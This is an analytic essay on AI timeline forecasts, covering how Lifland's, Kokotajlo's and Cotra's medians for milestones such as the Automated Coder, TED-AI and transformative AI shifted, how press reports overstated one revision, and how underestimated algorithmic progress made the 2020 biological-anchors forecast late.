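Lifland's forecasts show how much the choice of milestone can change an apparent revision. In April 2025 Lifland gave a median of 2030 for the Superhuman Coder and added a year to get 2031 for TED-AI. By January 2026 the medians were mid-2032 for the Automated Coder and January 2035 for TED-AI. If a bare year means the middle of that year, the possible comparisons are:

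| April 2025 forecast | Forecast by January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|
| SC, 2030 | AC, mid-2032 | 2 years |
| SC, 2030 | TED-AI, January 2035 | 4.5 years |
| TED-AI, 2031 | TED-AI, January 2035 | 3.5 years |

Only the last row compares equivalent forecasts. The first row understates the delay to full coding automation because the Automated Coder is the easier milestone, and Lifland would have expected it before 2030 when he made the earlier forecast.

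Forecasts of different milestones can't be converted to one milestone by adding a fixed number of years, because forecasters disagree about how many years to add. With Lifland's settings, the model's medians for the Automated Coder and TED-AI were about five and a half years apart. Lifland's own medians were two and a half years apart, after moving the model's Automated Coder date 18 months later and its TED-AI date 18 months earlier. Lifland moved the TED-AI date earlier because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

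In November 2026, forecasters began to dispute how quickly AI would progress from automating AI research to general ability. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made the Superhuman AI Researcher their main milestone. They all expected it to arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their largest source of evidence was a METR report on how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that this report concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence later usually argue that progress after that point will be slow, for example because AI companies will need to collect data in other fields. METR's findings do not address that argument. Mowshowitz, by contrast, expects TED-AI to follow quickly, because a company could use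 its automated researchers to build better AI.

Tadepalli is right that evidence for an earlier Superhuman AI Researcher does not by itself shorten the next step. The AI Futures Project calls its own translation from research ability to general ability "very rough". Analysts who convert between these milestones should therefore treat the conversion as another uncertain input and not attribute the resulting change in date to evidence about research speed alone.

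Different milestones can also exaggerate a disagreement between two people. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil has a median of 2040 for full automation, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. When asked for the probability of the same event, an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil gave about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%, which both thought was not a huge difference.

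### The same researchers, 2047 and 2116

Two descriptions of what seems to be one milestone can produce very different medians. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had recently published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about high-level machine intelligence, which arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 answered a question about full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions asked when each milestone would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted the technology.

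Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The second date should be no later than the first, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ by 69 years, but they suggest several possible reasons:

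- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the later date may include the risk of a catastrophe.
- Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.
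- Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

The gap also appeared in the 2016 survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes. That survey gave a 50% probability of full automation of labour within 122 years. Grace and colleagues put its date for machines that can do every task at 2061, 45 years after the survey.

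The form of the question also affected the forecasts. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the probability of arrival by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which arrival would have certain probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's 50% date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date had moved since the 2022 survey. But the wording does not seem to explain that move, since even the 34-year answer was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022.

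From 2022 to 2023 the date for every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Both changes shortened the remaining wait by about a third, from 37 years to 24 for tasks and from 142 to 93 for occupations. The same proportional change moves the date of a more distant milestone by more years, so revisions for different milestones are not comparable in years alone.

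### The press reports of January 2026

By January 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved about two and a half years later. Several newspapers overstated the change that month, reporting that he had moved his forecast for the arrival of superintelligence from 2027 to 2034.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave 2027 as their mode in *AI 2027*. They added a note explaining this to the scenario's web page on 22 November 2025, several weeks before the articles appeared. The 2034 date came from a median-parameter run on the AI Futures Model's website, which used Lifland's settings by default. Text in the corner of the page explained this, but the articles treated the dates as Kokotajlo's.

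The Guardian's article, which also appeared as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. But it compared that year with the new model's dates, the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, without explaining that these were a different kind of figure. Inc. magazine's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opens by wrongly claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario's darker ending, AI kills everyone in mid-2030, and the scenario's authors had never been confident of any date.

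In its correction, the AI Futures Project said that the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post had each compared the old mode with a median-parameter run and mistaken Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with a new median that Kokotajlo had posted on X. The project accepted part of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or new mode, and it changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings.

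It also published medians for TED-AI, its definition of AGI, that readers could compare directly:

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later |
| The press comparison | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years later |

About one of the seven years in the press comparison is the gap between Kokotajlo's mode and median in April 2025. About two and a half years reflect a real change in Kokotajlo's view. The other three and a half come from Lifland's settings, the use of model output without the forecaster's adjustments, and the harder milestone, since the 2034 date was for superintelligence and Kokotajlo's new median was for TED-AI. The articles were right that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but nearly two thirds of the delay they reported came from comparing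 mismatched figures.

### The change of condition in August 2026

The AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that their supplementary material had implied that the forecasts did. In practice they had not thought much about such slowdowns, and some of them had explicitly assumed that none would occur. They decided that all their forecasts would from then on assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which they considered more informative than trying to include the chances of slowdowns of various sizes.

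Conditioning on no slowdown can move a median by years. Suppose that, without a slowdown, a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2027 to the start of 2035. The conditional median is the start of 2031. If there is also a 25% chance that governments delay the milestone beyond 2035, the unconditional median is in the spring of 2032, 16 months later than the conditional one. With a 40% chance of such a delay, it is 32 months later than the conditional one. A forecaster who switched from the unconditional to the conditional median would appear to have moved to an earlier date, even if their views of the technology and of governments had not changed.

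Readers cannot correct the earlier figures for the new condition because the forecasters did not state how likely they thought a slowdown was or how long it would last. The correction would also differ between forecasters. Those who had allowed for a slowdown gave later medians than they would have under the new condition, while those who had assumed none would need no correction. Dates moved only slightly earlier in August, so even a modest correction could account for much of the change. The same update also introduced new ways to estimate the compute an Automated Coder would need, which makes the effect of the condition even harder to isolate.

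Conditional forecasts are also harder to check. In a November post, the group forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and also urged AI companies to pause. If the companies do pause and 2027 passes without such a system, the forecast will not have been tested, because its condition will not have held.

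## A forecaster's own account: the 2022 move from 2050 to 2040

In August 2022, two years after finishing most of the work on the biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra published a post explaining why she now expected transformative AI (TAI) sooner. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance but did not say how many years each took off her forecast.

| | 2020 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
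| Chance of TAI by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Median date | About 2050 | About 2040 |
| Chance of TAI by 2050 | 50% | 60% |

The 2020 figures came from the model, although Cotra said they were close to her own beliefs at the time. The 2022 figures were personal judgements, and the post reported no new run of the model.

Cotra also expressed the change as a likelihood ratio, which is the new odds divided by the old odds. A 15% chance is odds of 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.18, and a 35% chance is odds of 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or 0.54, so the ratio is about three. On Cotra's reading, what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. For arrival by 2050, the ratio was only 1.5.

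Likelihood ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so Cotra could in principle have split the factor of three among her reasons. But her most important reason would not have fit, because it was about what a transformative system has to be able to do.

### The reasons for an earlier date

| Reason, in Cotra's order | Input it changes |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is enough for TAI | Model size and effective horizon length |
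| The first transformative systems may not need to learn new skills efficiently | Effective horizon length |
| A scaled-up language model ("GPT-N") deserves its own hypothesis | Horizon length within the short-horizon hypothesis |
| Spending and research respond to AI progress | Growth of spending, hardware and algorithms |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | Probability that scaling is enough |
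| Some benchmarks fell faster than forecasters expected | No single input |
| Computation was cheaper in 2020 than the model assumed | Starting level of computation per dollar |

In 2020 Cotra had pictured a system that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because that would speed up AI progress so much that systems able to automate the rest of science would soon follow. In a simplified example, AI developers need ten more years to work out how to train an AI scientist. If they get AI that speeds up their field tenfold, they need only one more year.

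Cotra kept the formal definition of TAI but now thought a less capable system could bring it about. Her argument also implies an earlier date for the more capable system she had pictured in 2020, but how much earlier depends on how much AI research speeds up. One commenter doubted that the speedup would be large, because a shortage of computation often limits AI research more than a shortage of people does.

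The next reason depends on the lower bar. Cotra had thought that a transformative model might need meta-learning, which here means training on many examples of mastering a new skill. If a person takes weeks to learn each skill, each example takes the model a long time too, so the effective horizon length is long. This possibility had pushed her median horizon up to several subjective hours. Over the next two years, she came to think that an AI that mainly does AI research could manage without such training, though she had seen little evidence that the training itself had come to need less compute. Programmers have produced a huge amount of code to train on, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking behind the experiment.

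After deciding that short horizons were more plausible, Cotra reconsidered how the model represented them. The short-horizon hypothesis had spread its probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, with a midpoint of about 32. A pure language model such as GPT-3 has a horizon of about one second. Cotra now put significant weight on the possibility that TAI would take about as much computation as training a language model the size of a brain. Developers might also use other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, as long as they needed far less data than text prediction.

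The fourth reason concerns the supply of computation. Cotra said she had not put much thought into the 2020 model's trends for spending, hardware and algorithms. By 2022 she expected profitable AI products to attract more research money than those trends implied, and she expected early AI systems to do some of the research. Tom Davidson was already working on a model that included these feedback effects.

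Continued scaling mattered less because Cotra had largely assumed it in her model. In 2020 she had given an 80% chance that scaling up existing techniques would produce TAI without an astronomical amount of computation. Deep learning could have "hit a wall" by 2022 but hadn't, which made her modestly more confident.

Cotra was unsure how much weight to give the benchmark results. A commenter said that most of the surprise came from two benchmarks, MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), and that the record scores on both came from fairly simple techniques and massive computation. If so, the results count against her first reason, because they suggest that the main constraint is computation, which automating researchers' work would not remove.

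The last reason was a correction to the 2020 report's estimate of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which Cotra now thought was almost ten times too low. She had used a chip that was about to be superseded (a factor of 2.5), overlooked the discounts that large companies get (another 2.5), and assumed that training uses a third of a chip's capacity when about half was realistic (1.5).

Cotra's four most important reasons came largely from rethinking what TAI requires and how AI research works. The fifth and sixth were news about what AI systems could do. Someone who already believed in 2020 that automating AI research would be enough for TAI would therefore have had much less reason than Cotra to move their date by ten years.

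### Rough estimates in years

Some of the reasons can be converted into years using the numbers Cotra gave, although the conversions below are not hers. Correcting computation per dollar accounts for 0.97 orders of magnitude, and moving the short-horizon hypothesis from 32 subjective seconds to one accounts for 1.5. The number of years each change saves depends on how fast effective compute is growing. One row uses growth of 3.6-fold a year, which is what the 2020 report assumed according to Astral Codex Ten. The other two rows use Cotra's assumption that computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, and the middle row also applies that doubling time to algorithms.

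| What is growing | Orders of magnitude a year | Cheaper computation | Horizon of 1 second instead of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at 3.6-fold a year | 0.56 | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Hardware and algorithms only | 0.24 | 4.0 years | 6.3 years |
| Hardware only | 0.12 | 8.1 years | 12.5 years |

The relevant growth rate is the one in the years just before TAI arrives, because those are the years that extra compute removes from the wait. Cotra expected spending to become hard to increase in the 2040s or 2050s, so the top row is the better guide if TAI arrives while spending is still rising quickly, and the middle row is better if it arrives after that growth slows. The cheaper computation then explains roughly two to four of the ten years.

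The horizon figures apply only to the short-horizon hypothesis, which had a 20% probability in 2020. Averaged over all the hypotheses, the change amounts to 0.3 orders of magnitude, or about half a year at the fastest growth rate. Moving probability from longer horizons to shorter ones would have a larger effect. Going from three subjective hours to 32 seconds lowers the requirement by 2.5 orders of magnitude, which equals 4.5 years of 3.6-fold annual growth.

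The lower bar also allows a smaller model. In the formula from the 2020 report, a model with a tenth of the parameters needs about a tenth of the computation per subjective second and fewer learning signals, by a factor of 10⁰·⁸. Together these reductions lower the requirement by 1.8 orders of magnitude, or 3.2 years. Cotra did not say how much smaller she thought the model could be.

These estimates give a rough check on Cotra's ranking of her reasons. If the correction to computation per dollar was the least important of the seven and moved the date by 1.7 years, all seven together should have moved it by at least 12. That is compatible with a ten-year move, given some overlap and her updates in the other direction. If the correction was worth four years, the total would be at least 28, which is hard to reconcile with ten. Continued scaling also seems to have had too small an effect for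 its place in the list. Raising the 80% probability to 85% would have lifted the chance of TAI by 2050 from 50% to about 53%, bringing the median forward by little more than a year. Cotra probably ranked the reasons more by how much they changed her picture of TAI than by how many years they removed.

### The updates toward later dates

Two developments had pushed Cotra toward later dates, though she thought them much weaker than the reasons on the other side.

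She was surprised that companies had not found more valuable uses for language models. She had expected personal assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, and coding assistants that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. Either the models were less impressive than they had seemed, or turning a capable model into a useful product was harder than she had thought. A commenter suggested that large companies were holding models back because they feared harm and bad publicity.

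The other development was Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind described in 2022. The 2020 report had assumed that the data needed to train a model grows in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power of 0.8. DeepMind's experiments indicated that developers should increase data in direct proportion to parameters to get the best performance from a given amount of computation. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher with about the same training computation. It had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but DeepMind trained it on more than four times as much text.

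Cotra counted this as a reason for a later date because her model starts from the size of the brain and then estimates how much data a network of that size needs. If it needs more data, training takes more compute. Several commenters did not see why a way to reach a given performance with less compute should delay TAI, since developers could still train models the old way.

Both conclusions follow from the same experiments:

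- **With model size fixed**, the requirement rises. For the 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters in the 2020 report, the old formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁴ learning signals. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 units of text per parameter gives 6 × 10¹⁵, or 0.97 orders of magnitude more.
- **With performance fixed**, the requirement falls, because developers can reach the same score with a smaller model and less computation.

At 3.6-fold growth, the first calculation puts TAI 1.7 years later. For the hypotheses that use the formula, this delay almost exactly cancels the gain from cheaper computation.

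The crux is whether brain size is evidence of how large a machine needs to be. One commenter argued that it may be weak evidence. An animal can get twice as much experience only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, so brains may have evolved to be larger than they would have if data were easier to get. A smaller artificial network trained on far more data might then match a human. Another commenter replied that people learn from much better organised material than a language model does, and that Chinchilla's ratio may hold only for one kind of network trained on unsorted internet text.

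The case for an earlier date seems stronger. A discovery that gives developers more options should not delay them unless it also shows that the old options were worse than everyone had believed. That could be true here if data is scarce. A commenter cited an estimate of 3.2 trillion units of public text, far less than even the old formula requires. But a data shortage is a separate constraint from the price of computation, and Cotra's model did not include it.

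### Doubts about the shape of the distribution

Cotra's post gave enough probabilities for readers to work out how likely she thought TAI was in each period. She put the chance at 10% by 2026 and 15% by 2030, which, with the later figures, gives these averages:

| Period | Added probability | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2030 | 5 points | 1.25 points |
| 2030 to 2036 | 20 points | 3.3 points |
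| 2036 to 2040 | 15 points | 3.75 points |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10 points | 1 point |

Commenters saw no reason for TAI to become less likely in the late 2020s if it had a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, and suggested either halving that figure or moving it to 2027 or 2028. They were also puzzled by the steep fall in probability after 2040. If TAI had not arrived by then, Cotra's figures implied only a 20% chance that it would arrive in the next ten years.

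Cotra defended the general shape of the curve. She argued that spending on large training runs was rising quickly from a low base, so the chance of reaching any given requirement was rising quickly too. Further increases would be harder once developers were spending tens of billions of dollars on a run. A commenter agreed but said that nobody could be confident the slowdown would come right around 2040, and that allowing for this uncertainty would smooth the curve.

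Because Cotra's probability of TAI rises more slowly after 2040, a small loss of confidence would have moved her median further than an equal gain. If she had been five percentage points less confident of TAI by 2040 and had kept the later rate of one point a year, her median would have been 2045. If she had been five points more confident, it would have been late 2038.

### Social pressure and the limits of self-report

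Cotra thought that social incentives might be distorting her forecast in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier view look less reasonable, so she had a reason to change her mind slowly and hope that the old forecast would turn out right. But most of her friends and colleagues expected TAI soon. For two years they had told her that her dates were too late, and almost nobody had called her dates too early, though most economists and machine-learning researchers probably would have. She admitted that she had been less curious about those sceptics than she should have been, and that she had spent far more time imagining fast progress than slow. Early dates also made her career choices look better. She did not adjust her forecast for any of this, because she did not know which bias was stronger.

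Cotra's post is good evidence of which arguments she found persuasive and which she rejected. For example, she did not expect a sudden jump in ability from the discovery of some deep core of intelligence, and she gave only about a 15% chance that training TAI would cost less than $10 billion. The post is much weaker evidence of which reasons changed her mind, or of what her median would have been without any one of them. Even a candid forecaster can arrive at a date partly by listening to those around them and then find arguments that support it.

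In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from late 2023 with Kokotajlo and colleagues, Cotra named the greater plausibility of short-horizon training as the biggest adjustment to her forecast, although her 2022 post had put the lower bar first. Kokotajlo had thought the biggest was the speedup from AI doing AI research. Cotra answered that these were "entangled updates", because a system meant to speed up AI research has less need to cope with unfamiliar tasks that give slow feedback.

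Cotra had no grounds for shortening the horizon until the bar changed, so it seems more accurate to treat the two as a single change. Substituting one input at a time attributes none of the revision to the horizon if the old bar is still in place, but may attribute several years to it if the new bar is in place.

A forecaster can also list only the inputs they thought to reconsider. One reader asked whether Cotra still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, when Hernandez and Brown had measured 16 months for image recognition. In her post, she had discussed how research might speed up in future, but not the existing rate. Years later, a critic noted that she had found about five ways to shorten her timelines, none of which was a simple increase in algorithmic progress. The omission shows that a detailed and honest account can leave out an important input, but it doesn't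 show that social pressure drove the revision.

### Cotra's forecasts since 2022

Cotra's published dates have continued to move earlier, but each refers to a different milestone.

| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | AI can replace 99% of fully remote jobs | Median 13 years away, about 2037 |
| January 2025 | AI adds as much to AI research as ten times the labour | Median one to two years after Ryan Greenblatt's |
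| Late 2025 | AI outperforms top human experts at all remote work | "Probably in the early 2030s" |
| January 2026 | Near-full automation of AI research | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| 2026 | AI can sustain itself without humans | More likely than not within ten years |

The 2023 forecast is most comparable to the 2020 report, because in 2020 Cotra had pictured TAI as a system able to do almost all remote work. Her median for that milestone moved about 13 years earlier, from 2050 to 2037. It was also three years earlier than her 2022 median, even though the 2022 forecast was for a less demanding milestone. In the dialogue where she gave the 2023 forecast, Kokotajlo's median was four years away and Ege Erdil's was 40. Cotra said she expected a longer wait than Kokotajlo partly because language models were still poor at learning new things while in use and at handling unusual inputs. She also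 said that useful products had arrived about two years later than she had pictured.

By January 2025, Cotra had reported that her timelines were "substantially shorter", this time mainly because of benchmark results. In late 2023 and early 2024 she had funded benchmarks of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI to master them in two to three years, but it was on course to do so in 12 to 18 months. She also deferred heavily to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, because they had more experience of using the latest systems. She shortened her timelines somewhat less because there was still no good AI personal assistant. She wrote that if one had also appeared, her dates would have matched Kokotajlo's.

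Cotra did not give a year in that comment. Another forum user got 2031 or 2032 by adding her one to two years to the median of Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher. That estimate is for an easier milestone than TAI. One participant in the discussion put their median for the stronger milestone about two years later.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Cotra said she expected AI in the early 2030s to beat the best human experts at anything they can do from a computer. She also recalled a panel where the moderator asked who thought AI would more likely than not be able to do everything humans can by 2030. Most of the panel raised their hands, but she didn't.

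Cotra's forecasts for 2026 gave probabilities for the end of the year instead of medians. On 14 January, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research and a 5% chance of AI that dominates top experts. She expected the longest 50% time horizon measured by METR to reach 24 hours by December. A month later, after seeing results for a new model, she wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, on the same blog, that the horizon would probably exceed 100 hours. Yet she left the chance of automating AI research at 10%. Other forecasters had told her this was too high, and the new results persuaded her it was about right. She thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026, because it would also require research judgement and creativity.

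In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate the most demanding milestone, a self-sufficient AI population that could run its own mines, factories and power stations and keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median is 50 years. She describes it as a late milestone, and AI would almost certainly have transformed the economy before reaching it. This implies that her median for TAI is no later than about 2036, at least four years earlier than the 2040 median she gave in 2022.

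## Checking assumed growth against measured growth: why the 2020 forecast was late

Later measurements suggest that the 2020 report's largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms were already improving. In 2022, Cotra did not include this among her reasons for forecasting an earlier date. An analyst can find such an error by comparing the growth rates assumed in a forecast with those measured in the following years and looking for the widest gap. This does not require rerunning the model or relying on the forecaster's memory.

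This check tests only half of the forecast. Nobody can measure the other half, the training requirement, until someone meets it, so the check would not reveal a mistake there. TAI has not arrived yet, so "late" here means later than current forecasts.

### The gap in growth rates

In February 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten published a comparison of assumed and measured growth. He took the figures from John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which compares Epoch AI's measurements with the assumptions in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's measurements, multiplied together, give 10.7-fold a year.

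| | Assumed yearly growth | Measured yearly growth | Shortfall in orders of magnitude a year | Share of shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8× | 3.6× | 0.11 | 23% |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3.0× | 0.36 | 77% |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× | 0.47 | 100% |

The 2.8 is the assumed total divided by the assumed algorithmic rate. The two appearances of 3.6 are a coincidence. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall, whichever input an analyst corrects first.

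Alexander found that the physical compute forecast was close on spending and computation per dollar but left out training duration. Longer training runs therefore probably explain most of the remaining quarter.

The split depends on which measurement of physical compute one uses. The fivefold yearly growth on Epoch AI's dashboard would cut the algorithmic share to 59%. Davidson's assumed total is also uncertain. Crox's post puts it at about 2.5-fold a year in the original version of Davidson's model, not 3.6-fold, and puts the measured rate at about 12-fold.

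### From growth rates to years

Cotra's forecast assumed that growth would slow down, so a single yearly rate describes it only crudely. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*, a discussion of Cotra's report, breaks down the roughly 13 orders of magnitude by which the forecast has available computation rising over 30 years. Algorithms and cheaper computation contribute 3.5 each, and spending contributes six. Half of the spending increase comes in the first five years, as the largest project goes from $1 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025.

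If growth is otherwise steady, this schedule implies 6.8-fold growth a year until 2025 and 2.3-fold afterwards, which closes a gap of 12 orders of magnitude in about 2047, close to the report's median. Physical compute in the schedule grows about fivefold a year up to 2025, at least as fast as Epoch AI measured. On this reading, the whole shortfall in those five years comes from assuming algorithmic progress that was too slow. The error in spending comes later, because the schedule has spending grow only about 1.3-fold a year from 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, although those totals cover much more than single training runs.

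Alexander concluded that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the 2020 forecast very close to current ones. The schedule supports this at first sight. Raising the algorithmic rate from 1.3-fold to threefold, with everything else unchanged, moves the date from 2047 to 2033. (Alexander also cites a rerun of Davidson's model that gives 2030, but that rerun lowered the training requirement as well.)

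However, Cotra had also limited how far algorithms could improve. The limit ranged from two orders of magnitude for the short-horizon hypothesis to five for the evolution anchor, and was three for the medium-horizon hypothesis, which she considered most likely. At threefold a year, algorithms would reach the three-order limit in a little over six years. Physical compute would still have to grow by the other nine orders, which on this schedule takes until about 2048, no earlier than before. The higher rate brings the date forward only if the limit is also raised, so the forecast contained at least two mistakes about algorithms.

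### Where the low rate came from

Cotra said that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress of the model's four main components, and that she expected many readers to change her assumptions. In the 2020 post releasing the *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the inputs "aren't pinned down well".

Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which estimated a halving time of 16 months from only six models. She also had some supporting evidence from outside machine learning. Commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved its running time about every 13 months over 21 years, and another researcher thought an older survey of six fields was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

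Cotra chose slower rates than these, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years depending on the hypothesis, for two reasons. Researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined benchmark, but they can't test improvements on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

The image study's halving time of 16 months is equivalent to 1.68-fold progress a year. The forecast assumed a rate of algorithmic progress that was 0.36 orders of magnitude a year lower than Epoch AI's threefold rate. The difference between the image study and Epoch AI's rate accounts for 0.25 of this shortfall, and Cotra's adjustment accounts for the other 0.11. Without the adjustment, the forecast would have been somewhat earlier, but most of the error would have remained.

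Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet's performance was an easy target, and that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard ones. The evidence for this comes from Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They estimated how quickly the computation needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, had fallen:

| Accuracy | Halving time in months |
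|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

AlexNet scored about 63%. The tenfold difference comes almost entirely from the last row, which is at the limit of what the best models could do at the time. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time falls by less than a third. Near AlexNet's level, the estimated halving time is already half of Hernandez and Brown's, which amounts to 2.9-fold progress a year. The easy target therefore seems to explain less of the error than the difference in method and data does. If this analysis had existed in 2020, Cotra could have got nearly the right number from image classifiers.

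### How Epoch AI arrived at threefold a year

The measured rate is itself an estimate, and a much less certain one than the figures for spending or chips. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected test results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. The tests measure how well a model predicts the next piece of text in Wikipedia articles and in Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The models' average error is called the loss. Ho and colleagues fitted an equation of this form:

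loss = A ÷ (N·eᵃᵗ)^α + B ÷ (D·eᵇᵗ)^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and t is the number of years since a base year. A, B, α and β describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. The yearly rates at which better algorithms make each parameter and each unit of text more effective are a and b. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so better algorithms alone increase effective compute at the rate a + b, and the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (a + b) years.

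The best estimate was a halving every 8.4 months, or 2.7-fold a year, which Epoch AI rounds to three. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. Even 1.5-fold is above Cotra's 1.3, but at that rate the shortfall would be much smaller, and algorithms would explain only about a third of it.

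Ho and colleagues listed several weaknesses. Developers adopted better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The equation cannot distinguish better algorithms from better data. The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in the dataset shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

### Disputes over the measurement

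Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the equation treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. If developers with better algorithms need less data to compete, and so use less, the fit will underestimate the value of data and attribute too much progress to the passage of time. Experiments put β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04, which suggests that their logarithmic growth rate is nine times too high. Correcting for this reduces threefold annual growth to 1.13-fold, which would mean that Cotra assumed too high a growth rate.

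Whitfill called the ninefold figure a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for many reasons. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if developers with the most data tend to have the best algorithms. The argument shows that the estimate is fragile, but is not strong evidence for progress as slow as 1.13-fold.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a group at MIT, tried to find the gains by experiment. The group removed modern improvements from small language models one at a time. These tests, combined with published estimates for innovations the group did not test, explained less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. The group then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with training compute. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the gains reached 3,360-fold,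 or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The switch to the Transformer and the better balance between model size and data that DeepMind found with Chinchilla accounted for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale.

This finding undermines the split between physical compute and algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the problem with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. When algorithmic quality is the larger of the two, capability rises with the square of compute. An analyst who divides capability by compute to measure algorithmic progress would then find a 3.6-fold improvement in algorithms whenever compute grew 3.6-fold, even if nobody had discovered a better algorithm. Part of the 77% may therefore come from larger training runs.

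Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar view from a literature review and tests on a small model. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined 3.5-fold gain, while published estimates of the Transformer's gain at large scale ranged from 10-fold to 50-fold. But the evidence for dependence on scale is still thin. The MIT group's largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the extrapolation extends several orders of magnitude beyond that. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimates algorithmic progress from released models, could not test for this dependence because too few of its models were suitable.

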